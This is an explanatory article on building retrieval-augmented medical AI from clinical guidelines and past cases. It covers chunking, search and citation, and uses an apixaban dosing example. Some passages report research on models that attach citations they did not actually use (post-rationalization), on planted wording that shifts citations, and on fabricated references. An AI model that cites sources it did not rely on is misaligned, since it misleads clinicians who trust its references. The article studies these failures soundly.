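# Retrieval from Clinical Guidelines and Past Cases as a Way to Make Medical AI Traceable

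## What a traceable medical answer is, and how retrieval is meant to give one

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In medicine the collection usually holds research papers, clinical guidelines or patient records. Part of the attraction is that the answer can come with references. A doctor who asks about a dose also gets a link to a source passage, which they can read before writing the prescription. Many doctors already use such tools, so it matters how far they can rely on these links. People tend to call an answer with links "traceable", but the word covers several properties, and an answer can have some of them without the others.

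### Guidelines and their grades

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional or public body recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. The usual definition comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), by the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body. It defines guidelines as statements that include recommendations "intended to optimize patient care" and requires that a systematic review of the evidence inform them. Under the institute's standards, the panel that writes a guideline should include experts in research methods, clinicians and people from the populations the guideline will affect, including at least one current or former patient. Medical societies write many of these guidelines. For example, the European Association for the Study of the Liver publishes one on treating hepatitis C.

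Recommendations usually carry a grade that shows how strong they are and how good the evidence behind them is. GRADE, a widely used scheme, rates the two separately. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists four levels of certainty for the evidence, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops if the trials have flaws. The recommendation itself is either strong or weak, and the American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* uses "We recommend" for strong and "We suggest" for weak. A strong recommendation means that the benefits outweigh the risks clearly enough for most patients to choose the treatment, while a weak one means that many patients would reasonably decline it. If a system retrieves "We suggest" and writes "should", it gives firmer advice than the guideline panel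 did, even though the reference is genuine.

### A dose to check

Suppose an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, raising the risk of stroke. The patient's serum creatinine, a blood value that rises as the kidneys fail, is 1.0 mg/dL. The patient needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. What is the right dose?

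The answer is in the drug's US label, the prescribing document that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. In the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban, revised in April 2025, the usual dose for this condition is 5 mg twice daily. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

- age of 80 or over
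- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

The patient meets the age and weight criteria but not the creatinine one. Meeting two of the three is enough, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

That is easy with the page open, but there are still several ways to get it wrong. The creatinine value is reassuring, so anyone who remembers the reduction as a rule about kidneys will give the full dose. The label also lists other doses for other conditions, such as 10 mg twice daily in the first week of treating a clot in the lungs, so a dose taken from the right document can still be wrong for the patient. A separate part of the label warns against combining the 2.5 mg dose with certain drugs, including the antifungal ketoconazole, so a complete answer for some patients needs two passages. A label is not strictly a guideline and has no recommendation grades, but it does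 the same job here of giving a rule for a class of patients that someone has to apply to one person.

### Why memory leaves no trail

A language model without a search system would answer this question from memory. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. What the training texts said about apixaban ends up spread across these weights, with no record of which document it came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced RAG, calls this store "parametric memory". It says that developers cannot easily revise or expand this memory, and that the memory gives little insight into why a model produced a particular output. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 251 studies, notes a further limit for hospitals,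 which is that the training data are fixed and leave out the hospital's own protocols and the patient's own record.

When a user asks such a model for a reference, it generates plausible text, as it does for any other request. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested the results in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. In April 2023 they had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, then looked up all 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals. They found that 47% of the references did not exist, 46% existed but contained errors, and 7% were real and accurate. One reference had the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed number. Such output is usually called hallucination, which means a statement by a model that is made up or that contradicts established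 knowledge or the reference answer.

These figures are dated because they come from an old model that had no library to search. Audits of newer systems mostly check whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. The study was also narrower than its fame suggests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not check the medical content of the papers, and a false reference can accompany a true statement.

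### Search, insert, write

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to consult in addition to what it learned in training. Before any question arrives, the builders cut the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, which the system stores and retrieves as single units. For each passage they compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that a computer can find similar texts by comparing numbers. The system then answers a question in three steps.

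1. **Search.** The system computes an embedding for the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar, perhaps the best five. A common measure of this step is recall@k, the share of the passages needed for an answer that appear among the first k results. If the apixaban question needs both the dosing rule and the drug-interaction warning, and only the rule is in the top five, recall@5 is one half.
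2. **Insert.** The system places the passages, usually with numbers, in the model's input together with the question.
3. **Write.** The model composes an answer and marks which passage each statement comes from.

The instruction for the last step can be short. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" when the passages did not have enough information to answer.

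The first version was more mathematical. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained a retriever and a text generator together. For a question x, the probability of an answer y was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes the answer after reading it. An answer scores well if highly ranked passages make it likely. Most medical systems since then have dropped the sum and put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, but they have kept the replaceable document index. Lewis and colleagues could update the system's answers by swapping this index, without retraining. That is a large part of the appeal for medicine, where guidelines are revised repeatedly.

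The same paper gave early evidence that a system with retrieval can still draw on what it memorized in training. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, it relied on a particular passage to begin a book title, then finished the title with no visible dependence on any passage.

Medical versions followed within a few years. *Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) described a system that searched a set of hand-picked medical websites, split the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and wrote answers with references in the text. It used only passages that reached a fixed similarity score, and if none did, the model was instructed to say that it had too little information. In a larger evaluation, also published as *Almanac*, Zakka, Shad and colleagues (2024)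 gave the system 314 clinical questions, and ten clinicians and other practitioners judged the results. The citations were correct for 91% of the questions. The errors occurred when the system relied on its own memory and could not supply a reliable source. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, a systematic review from 2025, describes other early systems with the same design, including one for liver disease and another, ChatENT, for ear, nose and throat medicine.

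The other well-known early study fits the name less well. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the European hepatitis C guideline and asked it 20 questions, five times each. Accuracy rose from 43% without the guideline to 99% with it, once the researchers had cleaned the text, turned the tables into lists and added instructions on how to read the reformatted version. But they put the guideline directly into the model's input instead of cutting it into passages. The experiment is good evidence of how well the model can use a guideline it is given, but it did not test whether a search would have found the right passage.

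### What "traceable" runs together

Suppose a system answers "2.5 mg twice daily" for the patient above and links to the dosing section of the label. That answer raises at least six separate questions.

*Traceability* in the strict sense means that one can follow an answer back to the exact versions of the sources used to produce it. *Verifiability* means that a reader can check a statement against the source given for it. If a hospital logs every passage and version but the doctor's screen shows only the dose, the answer is traceable but the doctor cannot verify it. Conversely, a link to the current label lets the doctor check the dose today, but if the system kept no record, nobody can establish next year which revision it used. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, use "traceability" more broadly, to include the route from a claim to its evidence and to any later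 corrections. They also argue that such a route is of little use if following it takes specialist knowledge or a journal subscription.

*Claim support* is whether the cited source, once checked, backs the statement fully, partly or not at all. An answer of "5 mg twice daily" with a link to the dosing section is verifiable, but a doctor who reads the section will find that it doesn't support that dose. "2.5 mg twice daily, because the patient is over 80" has partial support, since age alone is not enough to justify the lower dose.

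*Groundedness* is whether all the retrieved text, taken together, supports the whole answer. Suppose the search returned only the dosing section, and the model added from memory that a patient should not double up after a missed dose. That advice is correct, since it appears elsewhere in the label, but it is ungrounded. Now suppose the search returned both sections, but the model cited the missed-dose section for the 2.5 mg figure. The answer is grounded, but that citation does not support its claim. Papers use these terms loosely, and some say "faithfulness" for groundedness.

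*Correctness* is whether the answer is right for this patient. The answer "10 mg twice daily for the first seven days", with a link to the section on treating clots, is grounded and has full claim support. But it would be a dangerous overdose for this patient, who has atrial fibrillation, because the section is about another condition. The answer passes the first two of Peng and Feng's three tests for a citation, since the source exists and supports the claim. It fails the third, which is whether the source is adequate for the person and the decision.

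That leaves *citation faithfulness*, which is whether the model based its statement on the cited source or attached the source afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer in its weights and then found a document that matched. The output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues therefore define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. If only the causal effect is missing, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

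Khan and Bhuyan tested for unfaithful citations by planting evidence. They took an answer with its citations, copied four words of the answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. With a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions about web pages. These results show that a citation can follow surface wording, though they measure how often four planted words can mislead a model rather than how often citations are unfaithful in undisturbed answers.

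If the cited passage supports the dose, a doctor who opens the link and finds the rule probably doesn't need to care, for that one prescription, whether the model worked from the passage or from memory. The difference could cause harm later, if a new label changed the rule. A model that worked from the passage would change its answer, while a model that worked from memory could keep giving the old dose and cite the new label for it. For a doctor who does not open links, the difference matters even for the first prescription.

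Another property, *consistency*, applies to the system across many answers. A system is consistent if it gives the same recommendation when someone repeats the question, rewords it or puts it to another model. An inconsistent system may still cite a source each time, for example by linking to the same drug label when it recommends 2.5 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the afternoon.

Most studies of medical RAG systems do not test these properties. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies and found that only 26% tested whether the retrieved evidence supported the output, and only 12 (7.6%) tested whether the citations were correct.

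### Rules and precedents

The library can hold guidelines and past cases. A guideline is a statement of what clinicians should do for a class of patients, while a past case is a record of what clinicians did for one patient. A case base is a store of such cases, each with its facts and what the clinicians diagnosed, decided or did. A case becomes a precedent when the system shows it to the model, or the model cites it, to support a decision about a new patient. Guidelines are the more common choice. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 68 studies drew on them and 34 on electronic health records.

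Guidelines and past cases support a recommendation in different ways. For example, the case base might contain the record of an 81-year-old patient who weighed 59 kg, had atrial fibrillation and a normal creatinine, and received 5 mg of apixaban twice daily. A citation to that record may be accurate in every detail as a report of what happened, but the label's rule calls for half that dose. The record may not show whether the doctor made a mistake or had a reason, and even if the patient came to no harm, that is weak evidence that the same dose would be safe for the next patient. To check a precedent, a reader has to judge whether the two patients are alike in the respects that matter and whether the earlier decision was a good one. With a guideline, a panel has at least considered whether the recommended decision is a good one.

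Past cases also belong in the library, because a rule for a class of patients leaves out most of what is particular about one person. The Institute of Medicine itself denied that guidelines dictate "a one-size-fits-all approach to patient care". The label settles the starting dose for the 82-year-old patient, but it helps much less if the same patient also falls often, forgets tablets and bled from the stomach last spring. A doctor treating that patient might well want to know what colleagues did in similar cases.

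## Turning guidelines into a searchable source

Guideline panels write for human readers, usually producing long PDFs with columns, footnotes, tables and flowcharts. A retrieval system needs short passages that a computer can compare with a question. Before doctors can use the system, its builders have to choose the documents, extract the text, split it into passages, and label and index them. Errors at this stage are hard to notice later because a damaged passage still comes from a genuine guideline.

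### Choosing documents and getting permission

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidance for the National Health Service in England. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a system to search this guidance. They downloaded 2,164 documents in July 2025 and kept 300 general guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each. The documents they dropped included NICE's technology appraisals, which assess whether new medicines work well enough to justify their cost. Dropping documents kept the library manageable, but a doctor who asks whether NICE backs a particular new drug may need one that was left out.

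Builders also need permission. NICE's open licence lets people in the UK copy and republish much of its guidance, but it excludes uses in AI. AI uses require written permission and a signed licence, and NICE charges a fee for international use. Neither arrangement covers the British National Formulary, where British doctors look up drug doses, because NICE does not own the rights to it. The open licence also forbids changing the wording or structure of a recommendation. Although that licence does not cover AI products, the same concern applies to them, because a model can easily change a recommendation's strength by paraphrasing it.

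The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres in the United States, publishes widely used cancer guidelines. NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* requires a licence agreement for commercial use. NCCN signed one in November 2025 with OpenEvidence, an AI search service for doctors, according to The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*. In April 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its answers now drew on the guidelines and linked to the source documents. A rival service without a licence may have to answer the same cancer question from journal articles. So two products can cite different authorities because of licensing rather than medicine or the quality of their models.

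### Getting the text out

NICE supplies its guidance as structured files that mark headings, lists and tables, and Lewis, Thio and colleagues could keep that structure in their library. Many other guidelines exist only as PDFs. A PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page, so extraction software has to work out the reading order of two-column text and which number belongs to which row of a table. If it gets a row wrong, it can pair a threshold for one group of patients with the treatment for another.

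One remedy is to enter tables, figures and boxes by hand. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), which assigns each recommendation a class for strength and a level for evidence. They extracted the prose with software, but typed these other parts in as structured records and checked each one against the PDF. This gave them 627 records from selected sections. At that rate, 300 guidelines would need about 47,000 records, which helps explain why most builders rely on software.

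Another remedy is to skip text extraction. Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support*, turned 305 PDFs of eye-care guidelines into 7,001 page images, which keeps tables and flowcharts in their original form. Their embedding model handles both images and text, so the system can compare a typed question with a picture of a page. GPT-5.2 then discards irrelevant pages, and a model that can process images writes the answer from the rest.

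This system scored 0.39 on the hard questions of HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors, while GPT-5.2 without it scored 0.30. The system also splits up complicated questions and rewrites them before searching, so the images may account for little of the gain. Its citations point to a whole page, so the reader has to find the relevant line. When too few relevant pages pass the filter, the system answers without any guideline, so part of an answer can rest only on what the model learned in training.

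### Where to cut

The builders now have to decide how long a passage should be. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) explains that long passages give the model more context but also more irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to match to a question but may leave out something essential. Vollmer and colleagues (2026) use typical settings, showing the model five passages of 400 tokens each.

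The simplest method splits the text into passages of a fixed number of tokens, regardless of content. This can separate a dose from the criteria for using it. For example, the dosing section of the apixaban label gives the usual dose, then a lower dose of 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of the characteristics listed after it. If a passage ends just before that list, it contains the lower dose but not the criteria. A model that receives only this passage has to decline to answer or supply the criteria from memory.

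The second passage is more dangerous. It begins with the three criteria, followed in the FDA label by the dose after a hip or knee replacement, which is also 2.5 mg twice daily. A model given only this passage could easily treat all three criteria as required, because they appear right above a 2.5 mg dose without the words "at least two". The 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg meets only two, so the model would then recommend 5 mg, double the correct dose, and cite a genuine passage from the current label.

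Sometimes the source itself separates a rule from its conditions. The American College of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines for Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024), a summary of the European guideline, advises against reducing the dose of a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), the class of drugs that includes apixaban, "unless patients meet DOAC-specific criteria". The sentence does not give those criteria, so however carefully the builders split the text, the system has to find a second passage to determine the dose.

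One way to lower the risk is to cut at headings first, as Lewis, Thio and colleagues did. They then split any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices* describes two other methods. Sliding-window cutting repeats the last quarter of each passage at the start of the next, which would probably carry the words "at least two" over to the list of criteria. Small-to-big retrieval compares the question with short pieces of text, but gives the model a passage twice as long that contains the matching piece.

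*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested search on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover. One embedding model had a recall@10 of 66.0% when the system indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and 87.5% when it indexed whole documents as overlapping passages of up to 512 tokens. The comparison shows how much recall can drop when text is left out of the index, but it is little help in choosing between ways of splitting documents. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) mentions a clinical decision support study that did compare splitting methods. Accuracy was 87% when the splitting adapted to the text and 50% when passages had a fixed length. The paper reports these figures only in passing, so they are a reason to test the splitting method in a new system, but not to expect the same gain.

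### Labelling the passages

A passage such as "consider treatment for people with symptoms lasting less than 14 days" is of little use unless the reader knows who issued it, what it is about, and when it was issued. Builders therefore attach metadata to each passage, such as the issuing body, edition, section, recommendation number and grade. The system needs these labels to write a citation that a reader can follow, and can also use them to restrict a search, for instance to the current edition of a guideline.

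Masimov and colleagues tested how much this helps. They built a coarse index of 525 passages, which kept most tables whole, and a fine index of 1,035, which gave each recommendation its own passage with its class and level attached. Unusually, GPT-5.4 answers from memory first, and a second model then checks each claim in the answer against five retrieved passages. Across all versions of the search, the system caught 59 distinct errors that a doctor confirmed. Over three runs, the coarse and fine indexes each caught 42 of these. Restricting the fine index to the right guideline raised this to 43, and restricting it to the right section as well raised it to 47.

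The gain from the filters is small, and some of it could be luck, because a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the errors. The researchers also wrote each question from a known section of a guideline, so the section filter had the right section to search. A hospital system would usually lack that information, because doctors rarely give a section number when they type a question.

The errors are a better reason to include metadata. In 14 of the 59, the model changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended", and in another 8 it gave the wrong class or level. Together, these make up more than a third of the errors. If the index stores the grade as a separate field, ordinary software can copy it onto the doctor's screen, so the model never has to write it.

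### Searching by meaning and by words

The usual way to compare the embedding of a question with that of a passage is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a question q and a passage p, it is

cos(q, p) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ pᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. For a question with the embedding (3, 4), a passage at (6, 8) points the same way and scores 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. A passage at (4, 3) scores 24 / 25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The best embedding model in the NICE study produces 2,048 per passage. There are about ten thousand passages, few enough for the system to compare the question with every one.

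Search by meaning can match "blood thinner" with "anticoagulant", although the two share no words, but it measures only similarity of topic. Lewis, Thio and colleagues illustrate a good match with a question about dissolving a clot in the upper leg and pelvis through a catheter, in people who have had symptoms for the past month. The matching passage, with a similarity of 0.95, recommends considering the procedure when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. This is the right passage to retrieve, but its recommendation doesn't cover the patients in the question. A high score means that a recommendation is on the subject, but someone still has to check whether it applies.

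Keyword search is older. The standard method, BM25, looks for the question's words in each passage and adds points for those it finds. Rare words earn more points than common ones. Under the formula in the NICE study, with 10,195 passages, a word that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of about 6.9, while a word that occurs in 5,000 has a weight of about 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds fewer points, and long passages lose some points because they contain more words of every kind. Matching exact words and favoring rare ones makes BM25 good at finding drug names and abbreviations. A passage about apixaban and one about a related drug may be nearly identical in meaning, but only the first contains "apixaban". BM25 misses synonyms, so a passage that only uses "anticoagulant" would earn no points for the term "blood thinner" in a question.

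### Combining the rankings

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They cannot simply add the scores, because a cosine never exceeds 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion gets around this by using only the position of each passage in each ranking:

score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

The sum runs over the rankings, and k is a constant, commonly 60, unrelated to the k in recall@k. Suppose the search by meaning ranks the passage with the apixaban dosing rule 3rd and the search by words ranks it 1st. Its score is 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323. Another passage that ranks 1st by meaning but 40th by words scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264, so it places below the dosing rule. With k = 60, first place adds only slightly more to the score than third, so a passage that ranks high in both searches usually beats one that ranks first in one but low in the other. Lewis, Thio and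 colleagues used a version that also weights each ranking.

The last step is often a reranker, a model that takes the question and one passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is. An embedding model processes each passage before the question is asked, so it can miss details that matter only for that question. A reranker can use those details, but it has to run once for every question-passage pair, which is slow. Systems therefore use it only on the best candidates from the earlier search.

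### How well the search works

Recall@k measures how much of the needed material a search finds in its first k results, and precision@k is the share of those results that are relevant. If a search for apixaban's dosing rule and interaction warning returns the rule and four irrelevant passages, recall@5 is 1/2 and precision@5 is 1/5. If the warning is in 9th place, giving the model ten passages raises recall to 1, but eight of those passages are irrelevant. This problem occurs in practice, as Kim and colleagues found that few of the passages retrieved for medical questions were relevant.

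Another measure, coverage, is the share of the recommendations needed for a complete answer that the finished answer cites. If a model cites only what the search returned, coverage cannot be higher than recall.

Lewis, Thio and colleagues measured their search on 7,901 questions:

| Search method | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By words (BM25) | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| By meaning (best embedding model) | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
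| Both, fused | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Both, fused, then reranked | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Fusion made almost no difference here. It lowered the share of questions with the right passage in first place, but improved the worst rank of any correct passage from 251st to 185th. The reranker brought the clearest gain, but the study did not test it on the search by meaning alone, so the search by words may not have been necessary.

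These figures are very good, but the test was easy in two ways. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, wrote each question from the passage that the search then had to find, so the question and passage are likely to share vocabulary. Questions from working doctors may match the wording of the guidelines less closely. Each test question also had exactly one correct passage, so the test did not measure whether the system finds both parts of an answer split between two passages, as with the dosing rule and the interaction warning.

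Builders can also train the embedding model on medical text. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) split 400,000 documents from a German hospital into passages and used a language model to write questions about each one. They then trained an existing embedding model further on about 8.8 million pairs of questions and passages. Mean average precision over the first 100 results, which is 1 when every relevant passage is ranked at the top, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 in a collection of about 174,000 passages. A physician checked 200 of the generated pairs and found that 18% had a question the passage could not answer, so the method seems to tolerate quite messy training data.

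The benefit of training nearly vanished when the researchers limited each search to one patient's records. A measure of how closely the final answers matched the reference answers rose only from 0.778 to 0.781, because the untrained model did well enough with so few passages to choose from. The study used hospital records rather than guidelines, but it suggests that a specially trained model would help most in a large, mixed library, and much less once a filter has narrowed the search to the right guideline.

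### Ranking by clinical priority

All the methods so far treat a guideline as a set of passages and select among them by similarity to the question. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) uses the guideline's own structure instead. The chatbot bases its answers on the American Diabetes Association's diabetes standards. Software extracts the recommendations, tables of diagnostic criteria and explanatory text as separate kinds of record, each with its section and page number, and people check the records against the PDF.

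A language model first picks the section of the guideline that fits the question. The system then collects everything in that section, always in the same order: recommendations, criteria tables, then explanatory text. A model writes a short answer from this material. Before the answer appears, a check requires every claim to have a citation and every threshold to match the retrieved text character for character. If the section does not contain enough evidence, the system is supposed to decline to answer.

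This design keeps a rambling paragraph from outranking a recommendation just because the paragraph shares more words with the question. It also makes the choice of section critical, because the right recommendation never enters the ranking if the model picks the wrong section or the question needs two.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested the chatbot on 30 questions and reported 96% accuracy, counting 19 fully correct answers (63%) and 10 that were correct but left out minor details. They did not run an ordinary search system on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the clinical ordering contributed.

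The paper's own showcase example contains an error. For a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL, the system retrieves the recommendation that 100 to 125 mg/dL indicates prediabetes, then answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. The reading is above the cited range, on the diabetes side. The threshold check could not catch this because 100 and 125 match the source. The system made the mistake when comparing the patient's number with those thresholds, which careful indexing does not prevent.

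### Using the whole guideline

One way to avoid the risk of picking passages is to give the model the whole guideline. Kresevic and colleagues did this with the hepatitis C guideline but did not compare it with a search system. In 2026, Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues made that comparison in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, using a guideline on concussion in children. They gave GPT-5.2 the same 52 questions under three conditions and measured which recommendations it cited.

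| What the model received | Coverage | Share of citations that were needed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 recommendations | 36% | 100% | 25 s |
| Top 5 recommendations | 47% | 79% | 25 s |
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 s |

With the search, the model never cited a nonexistent recommendation, but it left out more than half of what a complete answer needed. A doctor could not have detected these omissions just by checking each citation.

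The low coverage may be due mainly to showing only five results for questions that needed more, rather than to a bad search. Issaoui and colleagues do not report how many recommendations each question needed, but the averages fit about eight. Three correct citations would then cover roughly 36% of the recommendations, and four correct out of five citations would cover just under half. If so, even a perfect search could not have covered much more than 60% with five results. This would also help explain the better results in the NICE study, where each question needed only one passage and the top five results contained it 98% of the time.

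The perfect score for the whole guideline also deserves some caution. To list the recommendations each question required, the researchers took the citations from an earlier version of their chatbot, removed those a clinician had marked as wrong and added those marked as missing. The list therefore omits any recommendation that both the chatbot and the clinician missed. Still, the researchers used the same list for all three conditions, and the gap between 47% and 100% is too large for such omissions to explain easily.

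Giving the model the whole text works when someone already knows which guideline applies and it fits in the prompt. It doesn't work for a whole library. The 300 NICE guidelines come to about 2.9 million words, while GPT-4.1, one of the models in that study, accepts one million tokens. A large system still has to search, but it could search for the right guideline and then supply all of it. That keeps a dose together with its criteria, but the answer takes longer and the model may overlook something in the longer text.

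### Adding the patient

A guideline search needs facts about the patient. The right dose of apixaban, for example, can depend on age, weight and creatinine, which a busy doctor may not type in. Many hospitals' systems can supply these facts in a standard format, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026) connected this format to a guideline search in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS*.

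Their system fetches the patient's recent conditions, medications and observations. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short plain-English summary of these records, such as one describing an 85-year-old woman with cognitive impairment, injurious falls and hypertension. The system joins the summary to the doctor's question, computes an embedding of the combined text, and retrieves the four closest passages. The model then receives the summary and passages and writes the answer.

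This adds a step at which information can disappear. If the summary of the 82-year-old patient mentions the age and the atrial fibrillation but leaves out the weight of 58 kg, the model can find the right dosing rule, count one criterion instead of two, and recommend 5 mg. The citation would still be accurate, so tracing the error requires both the guideline passage and the summary that the model received. A traceable system has to keep both. A long summary may also make the search less precise, because the embedding represents the whole combined text. For a patient with six diseases, the search could return passages about the five that the doctor did not ask about.

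The evaluation hardly tests for these problems. Physicians wrote 70 questions about fictional patients, and some already stated the relevant facts, such as one about the first drug for a patient with diabetes and hypertension. On the dementia questions, another language model graded the system's answers 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the same Llama model without retrieval. This suggests that the guideline passages helped. It doesn't show that the system can find the decisive facts in a real patient's record, where the recorded weight may be out of date and the medication list only partly updated.

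### What the index settles

The finished index determines which sources the system may cite. If the index holds only NICE guidelines, and software checks that every citation matches a stored passage, the system cannot send a doctor to an invented paper or an anonymous web page. The index does not ensure that the model chooses the right passage or uses it correctly.

The drawback of this safeguard is that the system cannot cite a recommendation that is missing from the index, however important it is. The system of Lewis, Thio and colleagues has instructions to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" when the retrieved passages contain nothing useful. A doctor who gets this reply cannot tell whether NICE has no guidance on the subject, the guidance is among the 1,864 documents that the builders left out, or the search missed it. Test questions written from the indexed passages will not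 reveal omissions, because the index contains the answer to every one of them. To find the gaps, someone has to collect questions from doctors first and then check which ones the index can answer.

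## Retrieving past patient cases as precedents

Some patients fall outside every guideline in the index, such as a person whose blood cancer has come back after four treatments, one of which damaged the heart. For these patients, a retrieval system can search for similar past cases much as it searches for guideline passages. Several research groups have built such systems, and some have measured how much the past cases help.

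### The case-based reasoning cycle

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Computer scientists worked on it long before today's language models. In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the past cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse their solution.
3. Revise the solution where it does not fit.
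4. Retain the new case, with its corrected solution, for next time.

Suppose the 82-year-old patient needs apixaban, and the case base contains the 81-year-old who received 5 mg twice daily, double the dose on the label. The search retrieves that case, and reusing its solution gives 5 mg. In the revision step, someone checks the label and halves the dose, and the case base retains the new patient with 2.5 mg. If nobody revises the dose, the case base retains the new patient with 5 mg, and the next search finds two cases with the same error.

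Language models change how these steps work. Builders of older systems generally had to decide in advance which facts a case would contain, and write rules for adapting its solution. A language model can read a doctor's free-text notes, so a hospital can turn almost any record into a case. The model can also read several cases, a guideline and the new patient's details together, and write one recommendation based on all of them. Reuse and revision then happen in one step inside the model, so a doctor can no longer inspect a rule to learn why the system followed one precedent and departed from another.

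### From patient record to cited case

*Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal et al., 2025) describes a typical design for a system that helps doctors prescribe. Two later papers give more detail. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz et al., 2026) describes HemaGuide, which recommends treatments for blood cancers. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) presents a system built for hospital patients with pneumonia.

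Both systems first condense the records. In the pneumonia system, a language model summarises each past patient's symptoms, test results and medical history, and grades abnormal laboratory values as mild, moderate or severe. HemaGuide sorts each case into nine clinical sections. A model then expands the specialists' recorded decision into a fuller rationale, which makes the case easier for small models to use. Because a model wrote part of this rationale, it may not match the specialists' reasons at the time.

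The system computes an embedding of this text, as it would for a guideline passage, and compares it with the new patient's embedding. The builders' choice of which text to embed determines which cases count as similar. HemaGuide stores separate embeddings for several parts of each case, so it could match patients by diagnosis or by earlier treatment. Zoller and colleagues found that matching on clinical history worked best, and HemaGuide now uses only clinical history.

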